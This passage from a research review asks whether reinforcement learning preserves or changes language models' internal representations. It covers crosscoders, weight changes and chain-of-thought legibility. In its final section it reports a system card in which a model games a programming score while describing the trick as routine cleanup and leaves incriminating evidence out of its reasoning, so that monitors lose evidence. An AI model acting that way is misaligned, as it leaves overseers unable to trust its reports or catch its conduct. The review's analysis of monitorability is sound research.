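Two years later, several of the same researchers searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). They first looked for evidence that such concepts might exist by recording the network's activations for 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games, then counting how many independent directions each set covered. In one late layer, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269, about 5 per cent more. The raw positions covered almost the same number (730 against 728), so greater variety on the board does not explain the difference. The number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

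To find individual concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker lines that it had rejected. They looked for a direction v in the activations that was more strongly present throughout the preferred line. In its basic form, the method finds the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t,

where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines. Keeping the sum small favours directions that involve few activations. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

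Schut and colleagues then applied two filters to the candidate concepts. The first kept concepts that could be taught to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did, and removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

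The researchers then showed example positions to four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters became better at finding its choices in positions that involved the same concepts. In one example, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn near the enemy king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to move its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suggest that people, unlike AlphaZero, form fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a position.

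This result supports both sides of the argument about alien concepts. A system that learned without people formed concepts that the best human players had not been using, as the falling end of Olah's curve predicts, but people could learn at least some of them. The result is much weaker evidence of how many such concepts people could learn, because the researchers kept only the most teachable candidates. Many of the rest were probably familiar or applied to only one position. The teaching also required some of the strongest players in the world, and most subjects have no equivalent of a chess engine to confirm that an unfamiliar idea is correct.

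### Systems that learn to predict or imitate

Convergence looks stronger in systems that act but do not learn from reward. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, published in August 2026, tested networks that learn to predict what a simulated world will look like after an action. Each combined an existing image network, which stayed fixed, with a predictor that learned how the image network's output would change. The predictors had the same design, but the image networks were trained in different ways. DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images, SigLIP by matching images with text, and MAE by filling in missing parts of pictures. The fourth, ResNet, was an older design.

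As training progressed, the neighbour scores of the SigLIP and MAE predictors moved closer to those of a reference predictor built on DINOv2. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than the image networks, and they later became more alike without returning to the image networks' own arrangement. This suggests that they did not simply inherit their similarity from the image networks. With up to 50 passes through the data instead of 10, similarity rose in some cases and fell or levelled off in others.

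The ResNet version stayed different from the reference throughout, so learning to predict the same world did not overcome a large difference in the starting features. Weak performance alone does not explain the gap. The ResNet version planned poorly in most of the five environments, but in a simple maze it succeeded in 76 per cent of tasks, slightly more than the larger DINOv2 versions, and it still did not match the reference.

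The researchers also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained adapters between them. In the simple maze, these combinations succeeded in 72 to 90 per cent of tasks. In a harder environment, combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 62 or 64 per cent, while the original models succeeded in 90 and 86 per cent. Combinations that began with MAE almost always failed there. So the shared structure was useful for planning only between models that already planned well.

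Imitation can produce some agreement too. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a model that recognises actions in video with a separately trained model that controls a robot arm. They trained a linear map on each model's activations to bring the representations of matching actions closer together. Using these maps, they could identify the matching action more than 60 per cent of the time, and more often for tasks the robot completed than for those it failed.

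This is a lenient test of similarity, because the researchers counted two actions as matching if they had the same written instruction, and the robot's controller received that instruction as an input. The maps could therefore have succeeded partly by recovering the instruction from the controller's activations, even if the two models represented the movements quite differently. The controller had also learned by copying 100 demonstrations of each task, whereas an agent trained only on reward has no demonstrations to copy.

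## How much does reinforcement learning change a pretrained language model?

Unlike agents trained from scratch, a language model starts reinforcement learning with representations from pretraining. Researchers who compared several open models before and after this training mostly found that it changes a model's features, weights and outputs less than supervised fine-tuning does. This could be because convergence keeps representations in place, or simply because a short course of training leaves the model close to where it started. Several of the experiments support the second, simpler explanation.

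### Comparing models feature by feature

A sparse crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for several networks at once, which lets researchers see which features the networks share. For each token x, it takes the activations of the original model, a_O(x), and those of the tuned model, a_T(x), and computes a single list of feature strengths f(x), most of which are zero. It then reconstructs both models' activations from that one list:

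â_O(x) = W_O f(x) + b_O and â_T(x) = W_T f(x) + b_T.

Column k of W_O is the direction that feature k has in the original model, and column k of W_T is its direction in the tuned model. If only the tuned model uses the feature, its column in W_O shrinks towards zero. The normalised relative norm (NRN) expresses this as a share:

NRN_k = ‖W_T,k‖ / (‖W_O,k‖ + ‖W_T,k‖),

where ‖·‖ is the size of a column, here the sum of its absolute values. A score near 1 marks a feature that only the tuned model uses, and a score near 0 marks one that only the original uses. At 0.5 the feature is equally strong in both. The score ignores direction, so a feature can score 0.5 even if it points in different directions in the two models.

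### Reward and imitation on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained two versions of each of two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, one with each method, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. This is a different paper from *From Plato to Aristotle*, whose first two authors have the same surnames.

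One version learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several attempts at a problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The score depended only on the final answer. The other version learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only solutions that reached the right answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly on four of the eight tests.

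| Test | Qwen3-4B: base | Imitation | Reward | Qwen2.5-7B: base | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

Both methods greatly improved the models' mathematics. Outside mathematics, the rewarded versions improved or stayed about level, while the imitating versions mostly got worse.

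The crosscoders, which Shi and colleagues trained on the middle layer of each model, showed a similar contrast. Most features had an NRN near 0.5 under both methods. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features with scores above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable number near 0, which the tuned model had largely stopped using. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either end. A crosscoder trained on all three versions at once gave the same result, as did repeating the experiment with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from another family.

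Both models trained on the same problems, but the imitating model learned from another model's writing, while the rewarded model learned only from its own. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was also fifty times higher for imitation. Both differences would push the imitating model further from the base model. The experiment therefore shows how two fairly typical training recipes change a model, but it cannot show that reward itself changes a model less than imitation does.

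Crosscoders can also show differences that do not exist. The usual training objective keeps the list of features short by penalizing each feature in proportion to its strength and the size of its columns. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison of a base model with a chat model and found that this penalty had produced many of the features that seemed unique to the chat model.

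A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose that a feature has a true strength of 3 in the tuned model and 0.9 in the original. Taken by itself, the crosscoder does best by giving the feature the size w that minimises

(s − w)² + βw,

where s is the true strength and β is the weight of the penalty. The solution is w = s − β/2, or zero if that is negative. With β = 2, the value that Shi and colleagues used, the sizes come out as 2 and 0. The NRN is then 1, as if the original model lacked the feature, although the correct share is 3/3.9, or 0.77. An alternative called BatchTopK largely avoids the problem by keeping only the strongest features in each batch of tokens, with no penalty on size.

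Shi and colleagues used a penalty that can create false differences between models, so some of the features they attribute to supervised fine-tuning may be false. This error cannot explain why they found so few features from reinforcement learning, since it adds differences rather than hiding them. But a crosscoder can also miss real differences, because it has a limited number of features and training favors those that most improve the reconstruction. If reinforcement learning makes many small changes, this method is likely to understate them.

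### The features behind the wider gains

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features that helped the rewarded models on subjects outside their training. From each of five question-answering tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the rewarded model got right. They measured how much more active each feature was in the rewarded model at the last token of these questions. A feature qualified on a test if its difference exceeded 20 per cent of the largest difference, and 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B qualified on all five tests.

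To test whether these features affected the answers, they then set the features to zero in the rewarded model and, separately, fixed them at a high value in the base model. The table gives the change, in percentage points, on the selected questions. They did not use the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test | Qwen3-4B: removed from rewarded model | Qwen3-4B: amplified in base model | Qwen2.5-7B: removed from rewarded model | Qwen2.5-7B: amplified in base model |
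|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the knowledge they needed, and that reinforcement learning strengthened a small set of features that bring it into use. If they are right, an overseer could focus on a few dozen features to understand what training had changed.

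The choice of questions makes the results look stronger than they are. On these questions the rewarded model scored 100 per cent and the base model scored zero, so any disturbance could only lower the rewarded model's score and raise the base model's. LogiQA offers four possible answers, so random guessing would raise the base model's score by about 25 points, slightly more than amplifying the features did. PIQA offers two, so guessing would raise it by about 50 points. Only some of the gains, such as those on SciQ, are clearly larger than guessing would produce. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features would have been a useful control, but the paper's tables do not include one.

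The features may simply make the model treat a prompt as a question to answer, rather than help it apply knowledge to new subjects. The smaller base model scored 20.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give, since each question has five possible answers. A model that knows a good deal can still score this badly if it does not treat the prompt as a question, and training on any kind of question might correct that. Features with this effect would help on every test, as these did.

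### Features that keep changing

The finding that reinforcement learning leaves most features unchanged comes from models at the end of training. Shi and colleagues also saved each model five times during training, trained a crosscoder on each saved version paired with the base model, and listed the 50 features with the highest NRN. Under supervised fine-tuning, many features on the first list stayed on the later ones. Under reinforcement learning, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no features until near the end of training, when the overlap began to rise. The Llama model showed the same pattern.

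This is less reassuring, because someone who had studied a rewarded model's most distinctive features at one checkpoint would have had to start again at the next. Training stopped after one pass through the problems, just as the lists of these features were becoming more stable, so it is unclear whether the features had settled. Elliott and colleagues found something similar in their much smaller mouse-and-cheese experiments, where a network's internal form kept changing after its behaviour had stopped improving.

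The turnover may be partly an artefact. Reinforcement learning produced few features with extreme scores, so many of the top 50 probably had similar scores. Small fluctuations could then change which features made the list, even if the features themselves hardly changed. The top features from supervised fine-tuning had much higher scores, which would keep their ranks stable.

The way Shi and colleagues matched features between checkpoints is also a problem. They trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, but they warn that crosscoders trained separately may learn entirely different sets of features, so feature 2026 in one need not correspond to feature 2026 in another. The high overlap under supervised fine-tuning suggests that the features did correspond to some extent, but the match may have been worse for the fainter features of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Training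 a single crosscoder on all the checkpoints would show how much of the turnover in features is real.

### Changes in the weights

Researchers can also compare a model's weights before and after training, which requires no feature-finding method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for published models trained with a range of methods. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model that went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, had 86 per cent of its weights unchanged.

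Changing a small share of the weights can still have a large effect. A fifth of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model is 1.4 billion numbers. The changes made by reinforcement learning were also spread through nearly all the layers. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the changes to a typical weight matrix covered more than 99 per cent of the possible independent directions.

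Much of the apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.05 can change only in steps of about 0.00024, so a much smaller update leaves the stored number the same. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count with a method designed for this format and reports that 36 to 92 per cent of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the stability disappeared at a higher learning rate. The paper also cites a result from *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) that most of it disappears when developers store the weights more precisely. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change most weights, but only very slightly.

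*The Path Not Taken* also examines where the larger changes occur, using the decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. This breaks a weight matrix into separate directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches inputs along that direction. The directions with the largest values, called the principal directions, largely determine what the layer does. Reinforcement learning hardly rotated the principal directions and left the singular values almost identical, while supervised fine-tuning changed both considerably more. The individual weights that reinforcement learning changed were also less likely than chance to be the ones that matter most to the principal directions.

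A standard bound shows why small changes have this effect. If training adds ΔW to a matrix, the angle θ by which its top k directions rotate satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ_k,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the change and γ_k is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. If the gap is 2 and the change has size 0.1, the rotation is at most about 3 degrees.

Zhu and colleagues also found this pattern outside mathematics, in models trained as agents that search the web, use tools or write software. When they trained a model by updating only its less principal or smaller weights, about 70 per cent of the total, the result was nearly the same as when they updated all of them. Updating only the principal half of the weights worked worst.

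Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) did not find the same contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. They trained two models on a card game, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. They too found almost no change in the singular values, but the directions rotated by nearly the same amount under both methods, starting at 25 to 30 degrees. Part of the disagreement may arise because they included all the directions, even those with nearly equal singular values. The bound is weak for these because a small gap lets even a tiny change cause a large rotation. The posted text is an unfinished draft, but the result is still a reason not to treat the small rotations in *The Path Not Taken* as a general law.

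### Why learning from one's own attempts changes so little

In on-policy training, a model learns from answers that it has just produced itself. *RL's Razor* argues that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model forget less because it stays close to the base model. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/π(y)],

where π(y) is the probability the base model gives to answer y and q(y) is the probability the trained model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically.

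Suppose a base model has three ways of solving a problem correctly, A, B and C, and otherwise gets it wrong. Each of the trained models below always answers correctly, so they all earn full reward.

| Answer | Base model | Keeps the base model's proportions | Always uses A | Always uses C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0 | 1 |
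| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from base | 0 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 4.61 |

The model that keeps the proportions is as close to the base as a perfect model can be. To see why, let π(C*) be the base model's total probability of a correct answer, here 0.40, and let π* be its distribution over correct answers alone. For any q that always answers correctly,

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π*) − log π(C*).

The last term is the same for every such q, and the term before it is zero only if q equals π*.

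Sampling favours this solution over the others, although reward alone does not. In eight attempts at the problem, the model has less than an 8 per cent chance of producing C at all, and C earns no more reward than A when it does appear. On-policy training therefore mostly strengthens what the model already tends to do. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can move the model all the way to C if the teacher solves problems that way.

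Mukherjee and colleagues found evidence that the number of weights that change depends more on where the training answers come from than on whether the training uses reward. Fine-tuning a model to imitate its own correct answers left about 91 per cent of its weights unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left only about 7 per cent unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

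The penalty that developers often add on the KL divergence from the base model does not seem to be the main cause of this stability. In a comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, 69.8 per cent of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. Shi and colleagues also trained without the penalty.

Even without a penalty, common methods limit how much the policy can change in one step, and Zhu and colleagues prove that this also limits the change in the weights. But each step's limit is measured from the model's current state, so it does not limit the total change, which depends on whether the reward keeps moving the model in the same direction. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so a thousand steps with a divergence of 0.0001 each add up to about 0.1 if their directions are unrelated. If the steps all go in the same direction,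 the same formula gives 100, which is far beyond the range where it holds.

### Convergence or inheritance

Two explanations fit the finding that models keep most of their features after reinforcement learning. The convergence explanation is that a capable model needs those features, so training that damaged them would reduce its reward. The inheritance explanation is that the model started with them and training changed it only slightly. If a model started with different features, reinforcement learning would draw it towards the features capable models share under the first explanation, but would leave it close to its own starting point under the second.

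In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran an experiment close to this test. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to do arithmetic with made-up symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value, which is easiest to find by working backwards. One version learned to work only forwards, another only backwards, and a third learned both but chose between them at random. They then trained all three on longer problems with the same reward.

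The version that could already use both methods soon learned which to use and got at least 95 per cent of the problems right. The version that could use only the forward method levelled off at about 60 per cent, and the version that could use only the backward method at about 50 per cent. Neither learned the method it lacked, although doing so would have earned much more reward. This is evidence for inheritance, at least for short training. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues identified the methods from the model's written work and did not compare activations. They also penalised the model for diverging from its starting version and trained only a small set of added weights, both of which would make new methods harder to find.

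The damage from supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The imitating models in the crosscoder study lost many features, though one might expect a model that learns correct solutions to keep them if competence kept features in place. A defender of convergence can fairly reply that these models also became worse at science and common-sense questions, so they were no longer competent across many tasks. But a reward for mathematics does not penalise a model for forgetting biology, so the multitask argument cannot explain why rewarded models stayed competent at tasks their reward never tested. Inheritance from pretraining can explain why they kept those abilities.

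The card-game study offers some support for convergence. Jin and colleagues trained models under one set of rules and tested them under slightly different ones. Llama-3.2-11B's score on the changed rules peaked at 17.5 per cent early in supervised fine-tuning and fell to 9.0 per cent by the end. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.4 per cent. The model recovered much of the performance it had lost, as one would expect if reward drew it back toward the more general solution it had moved away from. But when supervised fine-tuning had gone on too long, reinforcement learning could not restore the lost performance. The researchers also did not measure whether the activations became more like those of the base model or of other models.

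Zhu and colleagues argue that the base model's structure determines which weights change. Separate runs from the same base model tended to change the same weights, even with different data and methods. To test their explanation, they rotated the weights of two layers in a way that left the model's outputs the same, then trained the model again. In those two layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to the level expected by chance, while in the other layers it stayed high. This fits their explanation, because the rotation changed how the weights stored the model's knowledge but not the knowledge itself. However, part of the drop follows from the rotation itself, because rotating the weights alters which ones must change to produce a given effect.

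A more direct test would start with two base models whose representations differ, train both on the same reward, and measure the similarity of their representations before and after. If similarity rose, that would indicate convergence. If each model stayed close to its own base, inheritance would be the better explanation. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues made this comparison, because they studied each tuned model only alongside others from the same base.

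Both explanations could also be true, at different stages of training. Pretraining may bring models to similar representations for the reasons Huh and colleagues give, and short reinforcement learning may then leave those representations mostly intact. An overseer would benefit in the same way under either explanation, but only while the model stayed close to its base model. Inheritance gives no reason to expect that benefit to last under much longer training.

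### Old features in new roles

Most features of a rewarded model may be familiar, but its use of them may not be. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, studied the connections between a model's parts. Each attention or feed-forward block adds its output O to a running total H that later blocks read. They estimated a connection's importance by how much the model's error would change without it:

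ΔL ≈ −⟨∇_H L, O⟩,

where ∇_H L is the rate at which the error L changes with H. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, using mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved.

After training with PPO or GRPO, the connections were usually stronger on average, and their importance was spread more evenly. In one typical comparison, average connection strength rose by 19 per cent for a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO and by 14 per cent for a Mistral model trained with PPO. But on a set of college mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model's average strength fell slightly in three of the four settings. The pair trained with DPO showed no consistent change.

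A model's connections can become stronger and more varied while its set of features stays the same, because the model can combine old features in new ways. But this would make the model harder to understand, since an interpreter would have to trace more routes to learn how the model reached an answer.

The amount of change that researchers find also depends on which layer they examine. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tracked the regions of activation space that a set of concepts occupied, recording each region's central direction, angular width and range of vector lengths. When they used PPO to train a model to answer questions about pictures, the central directions hardly moved in the earlier layers they examined but shifted by up to about 13 degrees in the last one. The crosscoders that Shi and colleagues trained read only the middle layer, so they would have missed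 such a change. The shift in the last layer also fits the finding from games and mazes that PPO tends to organise the layers near the output around actions.

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 school mathematics problems. Most of the 18 mathematical concepts they tracked barely moved. A few became more compact. The clearest case was the minute as a unit of time, whose angular width in a late layer fell from 0.711 to 0.594. But the model's accuracy rose only from 51.2 to 53.6 per cent, so it had learned little that could have changed its concepts. The method also tracks only concepts the researchers chose beforehand, so it cannot detect new ones.

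Shi and colleagues chose their 50 and 16 features by the features' effect on answers and didn't say what any of them represents. To find out what these models learned from reward, an overseer would still have to interpret those features and trace how later layers use them. The overseer would also have to check the labels of the older features, because a crosscoder would still count a feature as shared if training with reward had changed its role, as in the earlier example of the direction for correct proofs.

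## Does heavier reward pressure make models harder to read?

The open models that kept most of their features had only brief reinforcement learning, whereas frontier developers now train on reward for much longer. Over the same period, the written reasoning of at least one leading developer's models has become harder to monitor. The few studies that look inside models trained for longer mostly find familiar concepts, but none varies only the amount of reward training.

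### How much computing power goes to reward

*How Well Does RL Scale* estimates that reinforcement learning for the first reasoning models added only about 1 per cent to the cost of training the base model.

Reinforcement learning's share of training computation was much larger by July 2025. xAI's announcement *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 processors, with more than ten times the computing power the company had used before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports a tenfold increase over Grok 3. If "at pretraining scale" means equal amounts of computation, reinforcement learning used about half the total, but xAI gives no percentage. The company also expanded its automatically checkable tasks from mostly mathematics and programming to many more subjects. The multitask argument depends on that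 kind of variety, so the reward pressure may have become less narrow as it increased.

Evidence since then is mostly second-hand. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post, the code-editor company Cursor disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, but doesn't say how much. OpenAI has not published the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning in its current flagship, and Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published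 one for their current models either.

Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model learns from reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that one attempt at a task near the limit of current systems may take more than a million tokens. If the task is graded pass or fail, the attempt supplies at most one bit of information. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, so the essay concludes that reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation. A million such attempts would supply at most a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes.

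That is little information for specifying new concepts, but more than enough for choosing among concepts a model already has. The estimate is therefore evidence against drift, but because models inherit concepts from pretraining, not because reward makes them converge. It applies to very long tasks, and shorter ones yield more information per token. It also limits only what the reward can teach, so a model's representations could still change in ways that the reward neither encourages nor prevents.

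### From invented codes to illegible reasoning

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had already seen reward change how agents use language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes two examples. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel trained small networks from scratch to achieve goals together, and the agents invented a code of abstract symbols they could combine somewhat like words. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models to play games in which one agent has to tell another which object it means. The models started with a human language, but some of its words shifted in meaning during the games.

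These cases are evidence for drift, but both involved agents that communicated with each other, so any code the partner understood earned full reward. A reasoning model writes mainly for itself and starts with much more knowledge of human language than those agents did.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, which its developers described as poorly readable. Penalising the switches made the text easier to read but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether the switching counts as drift, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation.

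Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025) provides a clearer case. It found that frontier reasoning models sometimes wrote apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. An AI judge graded the text by looking for meaningless passages. When Jose removed the illegible parts, performance fell considerably, which suggests that the models were using them. Part of the fall may also have come from the disruption, since cutting passages leaves the model with text it would not have written. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from a test by the evaluation organisation METR, that contains the phrase "Ear illusions" with no apparent connection to the code the model was about to write.

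Jose's result is evidence that the text drifted, but it does not establish that the concepts behind the text changed. Because the result is about finished models, it also cannot show which stage of training caused the drift.

### What rewarding only the answer permits

Sullivan and Koller try to isolate the effect of reward, first with theorems. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E[KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))],

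where P is the distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt x, π is the model's distribution, and the average is over prompts. They prove that a model can keep improving its reward while its drift grows without limit, since reward depends only on the final answer. Under supervised fine-tuning the drift has a finite ceiling, because the model has to keep giving reasonable probability to a fixed set of example solutions. The ceiling can still be high, particularly if the examples themselves are unlike ordinary human writing.

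According to a third theorem, raising any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning monitorable without losing performance.

The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, because its measure of drift includes changes that have nothing to do with readability. Suppose that after any given working, people write the right final answer 90 per cent of the time. A model writes exactly the same working but gets the final answer wrong with probability ε. Its drift is

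0.9 log(0.9/(1 − ε)) + 0.1 log(0.1/ε).

In natural logarithms, this is 0.14 when the model errs once in 100 attempts, 0.60 when it errs once in 10,000, and 1.06 when it errs once in a million. It grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The measure therefore counts avoiding the usual human mistakes as drift from human language, even when every line of the working is still ordinary English.

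Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but still count it as language drift. They argue that if people usually fail at a task, the same words would have to mean something different in a model that kept people's reasoning but gave correct answers. But the model could instead write correct reasoning that people can follow but rarely think of themselves.

Their experiments are more informative about readability. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, either by reward or by imitation of the dataset's worked solutions, with five runs for each model and method. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points and asked three other language models to predict the trained model's answer without seeing the question. They also had the other runs trained with the same method read each run's reasoning. The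 legibility rows below give the area between the curves for reward and imitation, and a negative number means that reward produced less legible text.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training, first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after reward | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
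| Legibility to runs trained the same way | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Its text was about as legible after training on reward as after training by imitation. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their text was less legible after training on reward than after imitation, even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. They infer that language drifts when a task requires behaviour the base model does not have, and that each run drifts in its own direction, because Llama and Gemma runs trained on reward were worse at following one another's reasoning than runs trained by imitation.

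This is some of the most direct evidence for drift under outcome-based reward, but imitation is a demanding comparison because the imitating runs all copied the same clear solutions and should therefore be easy to read and resemble one another. The comparison also does not show how far the rewarded models moved from their own base models. The evidence for the role of novelty rests on one model that differed from two others in more than its skill at arithmetic. Some of the apparent drift may be confusion. In Sullivan and Koller's example, a Llama model mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could be a new use of words or a mistake by a model that gets most problems wrong.

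Larger models do not simply become less legible as they improve. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave a weaker model progressively longer portions of each chain and recorded how often it reached the right answer. A model's accuracy correlated weakly and negatively with this measure of legibility (−0.39), and controlling for length hardly changed the correlation.

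The rankings do not suggest that reward was the cause. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, came 11th for legibility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the highest accuracy outside the GPT-OSS family, came first and third. A smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output came tenth. The legibility score also depends on thoroughness, so a model that skips steps scores badly even if it writes plain English. This result favours neither drift nor convergence. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders therefore depend largely on those developers for evidence about these models.

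### What GPT-6 Astra leaves out

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on 3 September with its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI has not seen evidence that Astra hides complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

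The system card describes tests in which Astra performed a task without trying to evade anyone. A second model, acting as a monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer or which steps it had taken. The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that detected 80 per cent and cleared 90 per cent would score 0.72.

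Astra's chain of thought was less useful to the monitor than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the relevant evidence, and to a larger number that are empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote more, and largely closed in three of the tests. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

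Brevity does not explain everything. In a test with health questions, OpenAI introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the change. Astra's final answers there acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so the reply sometimes included information that the reasoning left out. In a programming test, Astra tended to describe a trick for gaming the score as routine code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI does not regard these results as proof of deliberate concealment.

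These results show that an overseer can lose evidence without the model's language becoming strange. They favour neither drift nor convergence, because OpenAI compared two models that may differ in many ways and did not report whether their representations differ. The card also describes Astra as having less need to put its reasoning into words, but that might be true of a stronger model however its developers trained it.

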